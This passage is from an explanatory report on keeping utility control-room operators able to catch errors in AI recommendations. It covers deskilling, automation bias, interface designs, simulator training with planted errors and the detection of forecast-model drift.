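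Operators also keep their skills by using them, and automation takes away most of that practice. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. The first people to supervise an automated system have skills from years of manual work, but their successors won't.

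Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation, but the argument applies at least as well to AI tools that take over judgment. A scheduler who has corrected forecasts by hand for ten years can probably do it again when the AI forecast fails, but one hired last year may never have forecast a cold holiday without it. Marot and colleagues also conclude that grid operators should become more skilled and have a lighter workload than before, so that they can handle the hardest situations.

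Studies of skill loss give this argument some support. Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, tested how 16 airline pilots handled simulated failures of basic instruments such as the airspeed indicator and altimeter. He told Inside Science that the pilots were fairly good at noticing problems but not at investigating them. Similarly, a control room operator might see that the forecast is wrong but be unable to tell whether the cause is the weather, a meter or a large customer. The study was small, though an outside expert called its size reasonable for such expensive research. It also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much skill they had lost because of automation.

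*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced.

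The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to AI's help and searched less carefully on days without it, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

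The centres decided by date which later procedures would use AI, so doctors didn't choose easier patients for the procedures without it, which strengthens the study. The results make skill loss a reasonable concern for utilities but don't show how fast it would happen there. Finding polyps is a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, while an operator may need to restore a network by hand once in ten years. Operators already get little practice at manual restoration, so the skills most at risk from an AI tool are the ones they now use every day.

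### A simulated control room with AI suggestions

According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, AI decision support in transmission control rooms is still in its infancy, so there have been few experienced users to study. One of the closest experiments, reported in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), had 47 students run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student handled three scenarios lasting 15–18 minutes, in which controls for tank pressure or reactor temperature failed.

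All the students had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box of AI suggestions, which identified the probable cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm, and gave a shortened procedure with exact control settings. The researchers collected questionnaires, eye-tracking data and records of the students' actions.

Students with the AI suggestions reacted faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower task load. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the AI group had lower situation awareness. Eye-tracking showed that this group concentrated on the suggestions instead of the procedures during critical alarms. In the alarm-flood scenario, students struggled to recover the plant while following the AI's settings precisely.

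The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. Its abstract and conclusion report that awareness increased with AI, but the detailed comparison and the discussion report that it was lower. The paper also reports better overall performance without AI in one place and with AI in another. Within the AI group, students who followed the suggestions more closely tended to have better awareness, but they may have understood the plant better in the first place.

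The experiment also can't measure how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal. The students had little knowledge of chemical engineering or control rooms. Experienced operators might stay more aware, since they would know what the suggestions left out, or the suggestions might speed them up less. A utility could repeat the experiment in its own training simulator and include a few wrong suggestions.

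### How a better tool can let more errors through

These mechanisms can cancel out an improvement in the tool. Suppose 20 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and operators catch 70% of those errors.

Errors that pass: 20 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

The vendor then improves the model so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. Operators see fewer errors, so they check less and now catch only 20% of them.

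Errors that pass: 10 × (1 − 0.20) = 8

The tool makes half as many errors, but a third more errors reach the network. An operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift used to get a wrong one about every two and a half shifts. Now a wrong one comes every five shifts, and the operator misses most of them, so the tool seems even better than it is.

In general, the upgrade reduces the number of errors that pass only if

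e₂ × (1 − c₂) < e₁ × (1 − c₁)

where e is the number of wrong recommendations, c is the share that operators catch, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the upgrade. In this example, operators must still catch more than 40% of errors for the upgrade to help:

| Share of the 10 errors caught | Errors that pass | Compared with 6 before |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | Half as many |
| 40% | 6 | The same |
| 20% | 8 | A third more |
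| 0% | 10 | Two-thirds more |

If the upgraded tool made fewer than six errors per 1,000, fewer would get through than before the upgrade, even if operators caught none. A large enough improvement in accuracy can therefore make up for operators no longer checking at all, as long as the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones. They could well be more serious, because engineers tend to fix common errors first, and those that remain may occur in storms or after changes to the network, when the consequences are worst.

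The fall from 70% to 20% is only an illustration. Parasuraman and colleagues found a catch rate of 82% when the automation's reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. This suggests that a drop of about 50 percentage points is possible, but the study did not compare a less accurate tool with a more accurate one. A utility should measure its own operators' catch rate before and after a major upgrade.

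### Measuring over-reliance

Three measures cover most of what a utility needs to know:

- **Share of wrong recommendations followed** = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations shown
- **Share of right recommendations rejected**, which is the wrongful rejection rate already used to measure staff resistance
- **Time to notice a failure** = the time from when the operator could first have seen evidence of it to when the operator reports it or acts on it

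How often operators reject wrong recommendations should be measured together with how often they accept right ones, because operators who rejected everything would have a perfect score on the first measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people use AI. It describes a study in which the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept both its right and wrong recommendations. If the study had measured only how often people accepted right recommendations, the explanations would have seemed to help.

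Operators who follow an AI tool's wrong advice are not always relying on it too much. If the tool recommends a bad voltage setting because a transformer has an undetected fault, an operator who accepts the setting is just unlucky. Testers also need to know how often operators make the same mistake without the tool. If they make it in 15% of cases on their own and in 20% when the tool gives wrong advice, the tool probably accounts for only a small part of the problem.

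Measuring how long operators take to notice a failure captures omission errors, which never appear in a log of accepted and rejected recommendations. If the measured load rises more than 150 MW above the forecast at 2 pm and the operator responds at 3:20 pm, the recorded time is 80 minutes. An average of these times can leave out the operators who matter most. For example, if seven in ten notice a failure after about 12 minutes and three never do, the reported average is 12 minutes. It is better to report the share of operators who notice in time to act.

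As with wrongful rejections, most of the data will have to come from simulators, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If operators follow 4 of 20 wrong recommendations, the true share of wrong recommendations they follow could be from about 6% to 44%.

### When relying on the tool is rational

Some people argue that relying heavily on a good tool isn't a bias. If the tool is right more often than the operator, an operator who overrules it will usually make things worse, and checking everything takes time from other work. Skitka's results partly support this view, since students with the aid responded correctly to five more events per 100 than students without it. Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 32 graduate students, where a support system for nuclear-plant procedures cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

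Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error as well as how often the tool makes one:

Value of a check = chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error

Suppose operators catch 70% of the AI's errors when they check its output. If a routine forecast is wrong 1% of the time and an error costs $1,000, a check is worth $7 on average, which is probably less than the operator's time costs. If a switching recommendation is wrong only 0.1% of the time but an error could cost $10 million, a check is worth $7,000. Operators therefore have much more reason to check the switching tool, even though it is wrong a tenth as often.

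Operators can reasonably rely on the tool without checking it when it has outperformed them in similar conditions, they have no important information that it lacks, and its errors have minor consequences or are easy to correct. A two-hour battery forecast may meet all three conditions on an ordinary day but may not in a record freeze.

Even when the tool performs better than the operator, the two together may outperform the tool alone if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling good recommendations.

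Operators can gradually lose skills by relying on AI. Accepting a good recommendation without working through the problem may be sensible each time, but a thousand such decisions can leave an operator unable to manage without the tool, even if none of them did noticeable harm. The operator on shift can't be expected to account for this gradual loss, so the utility has to decide which skills its staff must keep and give them time to practise.

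## Keeping operators able to catch the tool's mistakes

Requiring an operator to approve every recommendation protects against over-reliance only if the operator can tell when to refuse. To do that, the operator needs information that doesn't come from the tool, time to look at it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to reject the recommendation.

### Why an approval click isn't enough

A "confirm" button alone does not help operators catch the tool's mistakes. It appears on a screen filled with the tool's own data, so it gives them no independent information to check the recommendation against. It also gives them no extra time before the deadline and teaches them nothing about the network. The procedure gives operators authority to reject a recommendation, but they have less than it claims if rejecting means phoning a supervisor and accepting takes one click.

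Spanish prison officials use RisCanvi, software that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, and can confirm or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so they can't show how many wrong assessments officials accept. But officials usually don't see the accuracy figure, so they have little reason to disagree.

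Skill helps people catch a tool's mistakes, but only up to a point. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people who were more accurate without help were also better at rejecting wrong advice. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, much as an operator would if the tool worked well in its first month.

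Grid operators already have one source of independent information, their own simulation tool. Marot and colleagues describe how operators work out solutions by hand and validate them in that tool. A utility that introduces AI recommendations should keep the simulation tool available to operators and make sure that it doesn't take its data from the AI.

### Showing when the tool may be wrong

A forecast of 10,000 MW is more useful with a range, such as 9,700 to 10,400 MW. Engineers have to check on past data that the tool's ranges and confidence levels are reliable. For example, if it makes 100 recommendations with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should turn out to be right.

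*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) shows how well-calibrated confidence scores could help people find a model's mistakes. Participants judged whether product reviews were positive, with help from a model that was 84% accurate. The model's confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them first. After the correction, 7 of the model's 8 mistakes in each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores, so someone who checked only those 25 could have found nearly all the mistakes.

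A mistake is harder to catch when the tool reports high confidence, because operators are less inclined to check it. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared three designs that took account of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right. When the AI was rated more likely to be right but was wrong, none of the three designs did better than the others.

The tool can show a separate warning when its inputs lie outside the range of the training data. The simplest version compares each input with its lowest and highest values in that data, but this misses unusual combinations. For example, a temperature of 20°C is ordinary and so is a January morning, but the training data may not include a January morning that warm. Engineers can catch more of these cases by measuring how far today's inputs, taken together, are from those of the most similar past days.

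A model can fail without triggering a warning that its inputs are outside its training range. One of the power-flow models that Jolotia and Pareek tested failed badly on a network whose size and other basic properties were all within that range. There seems to be little published evidence on whether such warnings change what operators do. A utility should at least make them specific, for example "4°C colder than any day in training; compare with the similar-day forecast", and test them in its simulator.

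Warnings also need to arrive early. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that would raise an alarm in advance when its confidence in its actions is low, so that the operator isn't suddenly left with the problem.

### Several options and their predicted effects

GridOptions at TenneT is based on the idea that an operator who sees three plans has to compare them. For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded three of the tool's eight users at work. The operators looked first at the congestion expected if they took no action, then at which lines were overloaded and by how much. They opened the tool's alternative strategies only after that, and checked the same line loadings for those. This is a good order because operators understand the problem before they see any solutions.

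The last step was to open a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time with a familiar plan, but an operator could miss a small difference in a new one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no poor suggestions.

Each option the tool suggests should come with its predicted effect on the network, preferably under more than one forecast. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, made switching plans for a simulated grid and then tested them with wind output that differed from the forecast. In two cases, all wind output was 10% higher or lower than forecast. In the other two, it was 25% higher on one side of the grid and 25% lower on the other. More than 75% of the actions still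 reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made overloads far worse. An operator who saw only the effects under the original forecast couldn't tell which actions would become harmful.

The accuracy of a predicted effect also depends on the measurements behind it. Conventional power-flow software can wrongly confirm that a plan respects every limit if one line's reading is out of date. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of software check on AI proposals and adds that operators need to understand the assumptions behind a recommendation. For that purpose, the most useful details to display are the age of the measurements, the equipment the tool treats as available and the forecast it used.

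### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not significantly change people's accuracy on beer reviews, although designers often hope explanations will help people spot bad advice. People working alone were right 82% of the time. Those shown the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those also shown an explanation were right 88% of the time. Each condition had about 100 people.

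Highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average didn't show either effect. Also highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer seemed to weaken these effects, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

Explanations help when they make the tool's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. "This plan works because the west line has 210 MW to spare" meets that condition, because an operator can look up the west line in seconds, but a chart of how forty inputs influenced the model does not.

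### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Some designs make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In one design, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

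| Share of people who found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a design that forced thinking | 57% | 27% |

The three designs that forced people to think raised their success rate more than threefold when the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall performance. People using these designs still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that asking for a judgement first works better than the other two. Participants found these designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A utility that chooses between screens by asking operators which they prefer may therefore pick the more dangerous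 one.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately when they form their own view before seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people judged defendants from witness statements, and in one of three cases the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who gave their own judgement first, 66.2% got that case right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

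But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, many people gave up a right answer. Only 43.2% of the group answered correctly at this step, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The method can also fail entirely. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

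A control room should record the operator's own judgement before showing the AI's, then compare the two. A scheduler could enter a rough peak forecast before opening the AI's. If the forecasts differ by more than 150 MW, the scheduler would have to check new evidence, such as the latest measured load, before settling on either. When a line is overloaded, an operator needs only a few seconds to note which other lines probably have room. Requiring this for every routine voltage setting would only teach operators to enter answers without thinking.

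### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options, which include most control-room recommendations. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

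The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same screen for several tasks, the AI alone was right about fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. People who know the subject seem better at telling when to overrule the AI.

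Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Their analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, as before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

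The update revises two of the earlier findings. Explanations and giving people and AI different parts of the work are now both associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither association proves a cause, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. People could also accept more wrong advice and still show a larger average gain, as long as most of the advice is right.

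Given these averages, a utility can't assume that an operator's approval improves on the tool's output. But the experiments varied enormously and few resembled grid operation, so a utility deciding what to do in its own control room should test the tool alone, operators alone and both together. Dividing the work also suits control rooms well, because the tool can search thousands of network layouts while the operator confirms details it may have wrong, such as a doubtful meter reading or a crew's position.

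### Planted errors in simulator training

Operators rarely see a good tool fail, so trainers have to plant wrong recommendations in simulator sessions. Operators should be able to detect each one from information in the control room. The errors should also vary, because if every one comes from an old measurement, operators will learn to check only for that.

The number needed depends on how precisely the utility wants to know the catch rate:

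n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If operators catch about 70% of errors:

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points |
| 81 | ±10 points |
| 323 | ±5 points |

Comparing two screen designs takes more planted errors. Trainers need roughly 90 for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%.

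These figures assume that every result is independent, but results from the same operator tend to be similar because some operators are more careful than others. If 20 operators each see four errors, and the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, the 80 results give as much information as 80 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 50 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 10 points to 13. It is therefore better to test more operators than to show each one more errors.

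Trainers also have to decide how common the errors should be. If the simulated tool were wrong 2% of the time, as the real one might be, operators would have to review about 4,050 recommendations to encounter 81 errors. In the experiments with meals, mammograms and defendants, the AI was wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That rate requires far fewer recommendations but would soon make operators suspicious. A workable compromise is 40 recommendations per session, two of them wrong. Twenty operators doing two sessions a year would then provide 80 errors. They will probably still catch a larger share of errors than in real operation, since they know they are in a simulator.

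Planted errors don't belong in live operation. An operator might follow one, and software meant to block the command might fail. Even if the software worked, the operator would spend minutes on a false problem instead of real ones. Operators would also start to wonder whether each strange recommendation was a test, and that doubt would be harmful during a real fault. Airports do add images of fake weapons to real baggage scans, but a screener can stop the belt while someone checks the image.

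### Time and staff for checking

A tool that saves time can leave operators with too little time to check its output. Suppose it cuts the work of preparing a switching plan from 30 minutes to 10, and an operator handles six plans a shift. That saves 120 minutes, and checking the plans properly takes 48, at 8 minutes each. If managers fill the saved time by giving the operator another district that takes 110 minutes, only 10 minutes remain for checking, which is less than two minutes a plan.

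The utility should subtract checking time from the time the tool saves, which leaves 72 minutes for other duties. It should make this calculation for the busiest hour as well as the whole shift. If a storm produces five plans in an hour, checking them takes 40 minutes, so somebody else has to answer the phones.

Time pressure seems to make bad advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though there were few cases to compare, but it did seem to pull people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. At TenneT, the three operators who rated their workload with GridOptions reported almost no workload, but Viebahn and colleagues note that results could differ in a more stressful situation.

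The NERC white paper warns that demanding constant, extreme vigilance backfires, which makes telling operators to stay alert a poor substitute for giving them enough time. Nobody can examine the three-hundredth voltage command as suspiciously as the first, and operators who are required to will either tire or check without paying attention. It is more realistic to specify which outputs need a full check, such as any switching during an overload, and to have someone review a sample of the rest later.

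### One overload, from alarm to switching

Suppose a line trips at 5:42 pm and the load on the parallel north line jumps to 460 MW. That is 115% of its 400 MW rating, which it can carry until 5:57. The screen shows the overload and the deadline but no solutions yet. It has a prompt for the operator to enter which lines probably have room. The operator picks the south line because they have seen the west line carry a lot of wind power all afternoon.

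At 5:44 three options appear:

| | A: Move two lines to another busbar | B: Send power through the west line | C: Shift 100 MW of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North line afterwards | 88% | 85% | 98% |
| Most loaded other line | South, 92% | West, 78% | South, 81% |
| Time needed | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Latest start | 5:53 | 5:54 | 5:48 |
| Oldest key measurement | 6 seconds | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |
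| Tool's confidence | 91% | 96% | 94% |

Option B looks best on almost every row, but the tool has been using the last reading from the west line since a communication link failed at 5:21. Its explanation shows the line carrying 190 MW with 210 MW to spare, and there is no out-of-range warning because 190 MW is a normal value. The line actually carries 330 MW. Option B would add 120 MW and take it to 450 MW, or 113% of its 400 MW rating.

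Several cues can expose the error:

- The measurement is 23 minutes old, and the screen marks it in amber.
- The west line's trend is perfectly flat, even at 5:42, when the trip should have pushed more power onto it.
- The meter at the other end of the line reads 330 MW.
- The readings at the substation show 700 MW coming in and only 560 MW going out, a gap of 140 MW.
- The operator expected the west line to be busy.

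The time stamp is the quickest cue to check, but some systems put a new time on an old value. The trend and the far-end meter would still show the problem.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a similar sequence for sudden outages, in which the operator checks against the most recent data before adopting a plan. In this example, the operator opens the west line's trend at 5:45, sees the flat line and checks the far-end meter. At 5:46 the operator marks the reading as bad, and the tool recalculates all three options with 330 MW. Options A and C still work, but B now fails. Option A passes contingency analysis, run on the state estimator's results, at 5:47, and a colleague confirms that no crew is working at the substation. If either check had been unfinished at 5:48, the operator would have had to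 start option C, the slowest, or lose the chance to use it.

The operator starts option A at 5:48, finishes at 5:52 and records "bad measurement" as the reason for rejecting option B. If the operator had simply confirmed B, the north line would have dropped to 85%, as predicted, and the west line's display would still have read 190 MW.

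## Detecting and correcting model drift

An operator can catch a stale meter reading in a single recommendation but is unlikely to notice that a forecast has become half a percentage point worse since last spring. Drift builds up over weeks and across shifts, so engineers have to look for it in the records. They also have to find out what changed before correcting the model, because retraining fixes some kinds of drift and makes others worse.

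### What can change

A forecasting model learns the relation P(y|x), the probability of each outcome y given the inputs x. In a load forecast, y might be the demand at 6 pm, and x the temperature, the day of the week and yesterday's load. The training records reflect both this relation and how often each set of inputs occurs:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x)

*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) defines drift as a change in P(x, y), which can come from a change in the inputs, P(x), or in how the output depends on them, P(y|x). In control rooms, the inputs that reach the model may also no longer match the true values.

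**A change in the inputs** means that the distribution of the inputs, P(x), has shifted while the relation between inputs and output has stayed the same. Suppose a gas utility trained its demand model on winters when the temperature never fell below −12°C. At −20°C, customers' heating demand still follows temperature roughly as physics predicts, but the model has to extrapolate because its training data includes no days that cold.

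**A change in the relation** means that the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. Rooftop solar causes this because the utility measures only net load:

net load = demand − rooftop solar output

If customers use 1,000 MW on a sunny noon and their panels produce 100 MW, net load is 900 MW. Once they have three times as many panels, the same weather and demand give a net load of 700 MW. In *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025), a model given only past net load made its largest errors around noon, and adding information about solar output greatly reduced them. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* found that adding installed capacity alone brought only marginal gains in California, since the panels' output changes with the weather.

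Data centres change the relation in the other direction. CAISO, California's grid operator, trains its demand models on several years of data, for example from 2022 to the present. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026) warns that such models may underestimate demand as large loads grow, because some of their training data comes from years when load was lower. The new load also follows different patterns. *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) describes the power use of AI data centres as highly dynamic and non-cyclic, so the hour and the temperature are of little use in predicting it.

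**A change in the measuring chain** affects the readings but not the network. If a crew replaces a pressure sensor with one that reports in bar instead of pounds per square inch, a reading of 60 becomes 4.1, and somebody will probably notice. If a thermometer is moved to a sunnier spot and reads 1.5°C too high, the error could go unnoticed for months.

One event can cause all three kinds of drift. When a water utility switches from a river to a borehole, chlorine decays at a different rate, so the same dose leaves a different amount of chlorine at the far end of the network. The water's temperature also changes, and its chemistry may affect the sensors.

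Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and some models hardly drift at all. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of 16 series of computer processor and memory use. Errors grew steadily on some machines, but most forecasts stayed about as accurate as before.

### The 2020 lockdown in France

The best-documented case of sudden drift is the COVID-19 lockdown of spring 2020. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, mainly uses for forecasting. The model adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, type of day, and the load one day and one week earlier.

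The model already used recent load as an input but still forecast too high. It had learned how much demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday, whereas during lockdown, demand every day resembled a typical Saturday's.

The researchers' adaptive versions multiplied each effect by a factor and revised the factors after every observation. They used a Kalman filter, which works roughly like this:

new factor = old factor + gain × (actual load − forecast load)

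The gain is larger when the filter assumes conditions are changing quickly. In one version, the researchers also specified a break at the start of the lockdown, which made the filter give much more weight to the new data.

| Average error | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
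| Adaptive model told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Nearly half of the adaptive model's improvement in the first month came from giving it information about the break. Control-room staff often know about such breaks before they appear in any data, so they need a way to report them to the engineers.

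The researchers used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to adjust the French model in advance. This cut the typical error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW on the first two days. The benefit didn't last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The mix also included a model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.09%, but it forecast too low while the others forecast too high, so adding it cut the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

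Even the mix had nearly twice the error in the first month that the standard model had before the lockdown. Obst and colleagues also used measured temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in operation would have been larger. Similar methods later won an international contest on forecasting load in unstable periods. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) acknowledge that they used trial and error during the contest and mainly present their final procedure, so a utility shouldn't expect to do as well on its first attempt.

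### Tracking errors

The most direct way to detect drift is to save every forecast when the tool issues it and compare it with the outcome. CAISO reports an average day-ahead error of about 2.3% across the areas in its extended day-ahead market since May 2026, which it considers normal for the season. Each utility needs a similar baseline for its own network and season.

Engineers should score the model's original forecast separately from the scheduler's adjusted version. Otherwise, a scheduler who corrects a drifting forecast every morning will hide the drift until they are away. Engineers should also track the direction of the errors. If ten daily forecasts are all 2% too low, the average absolute error is the same as if five were 2% too low and five were 2% too high, but only the first pattern suggests that load has grown.

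A load forecast may also be wrong because the weather forecast was wrong. To separate the two causes, ERCOT runs a monthly "backcast", which its *Load Forecast* page describes as rerunning the current model with the actual weather. If the original forecast was off by 4% and the backcast is off by 1.8%, the weather forecast caused most of the error. If the backcast is still off by 3.7%, engineers should examine the model.

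Fitting the same simple model to each year separately makes slow changes in the relation between weather and demand easier to see. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Load Forecasting Initiative* did this for 75 areas of the United States from 2000 to 2023, using temperature, sunlight and the hour of the week. If an extra degree on a hot afternoon added 100 MW of demand five years ago and adds 130 MW now, the relation has changed, even if daily forecast errors still look normal.

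### When the true outcome arrives late

Engineers learn how accurate a load forecast was within a day, but a model that predicts equipment failures 30 days ahead can't be scored for a month. In the meantime, they can compare recent inputs with the training data. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (recent share − training share) × ln(recent share ÷ training share)

Suppose the inputs include the oil temperature of transformers:

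| Oil temperature | Share of training hours | Share of recent hours | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50°C | 60% | 45% | 0.04 |
| 50–70°C | 35% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Above 70°C | 5% | 15% | 0.11 |

The total is 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 indicates a major change. The comparison should use data from the same season, or normal summer changes will be mistaken for drift every year.

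Comparing inputs can't detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when more solar panels are installed but the weather stays the same. Error tracking also has gaps. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), a paper on water networks, argues that a model's errors are only loosely related to drift. A simple model may smooth over a real change without its errors rising, while an irrelevant change in the mix of cases can raise them.

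It therefore makes sense to use both methods. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) describes a system that did so for 95 customers, generators and groups of customers on a regional grid. One part of the system compressed the weather and calendar inputs and tried to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error meant that the inputs were unfamiliar, while a large forecast error pointed to a change in the relation between the inputs and power. The system updated the relevant part after collecting 3,000 or 5,000 unusual readings. At one reading every 15 minutes, that takes at least 31 or 52 days, so the system would not have adapted for most of the first month of a lockdown.

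Sensor drift is a particular problem for tools that detect unusual readings. In *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated two water networks in which some chlorine sensors began to read 2% too low and arsenite, a poison that reacts with chlorine, sometimes entered the water. Their method measured how far recent readings had moved from a reference set. It treated a moderate shift as sensor drift and retrained the model, but didn't retrain after a larger shift, which could be contamination.

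The method narrowed the source of contamination to between two and five points in the network, with 7 to 34 missed detections and 122 to 266 false alarms in each scenario. The researchers set the thresholds by experiment for each scenario, which a utility couldn't do before a real contamination. Slow contamination could also look like sensor drift, and retraining could then make it part of the model's baseline for normal readings, so a utility should test an independent water sample before retraining.

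### A cumulative-sum test

Daily errors vary, so one bad day proves little. A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses until they become convincing. It belongs to statistical process control, a family of methods that CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest for monitoring AI outputs. Suppose a load forecast normally has a daily error of 2.0%. With all figures in percentage points, engineers calculate each day:

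S = max(0, S + error − 2.0 − 0.25)

The S on the right is yesterday's value. The 0.25 allows for ordinary variation, and the maximum stops a run of good days from offsetting and hiding later trouble. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 2.0.

If the daily error rises to 2.6%, S grows by 2.6 − 2.0 − 0.25 = 0.35 a day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.10 |

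The alarm sounds on day six. A rule that reacts only to errors above 3% would never have triggered. A sudden jump in error to 4.83%, the French average in the first month of lockdown, would raise S to 2.58 and sound the alarm on the first day.

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The last column below assumes that normal daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points:

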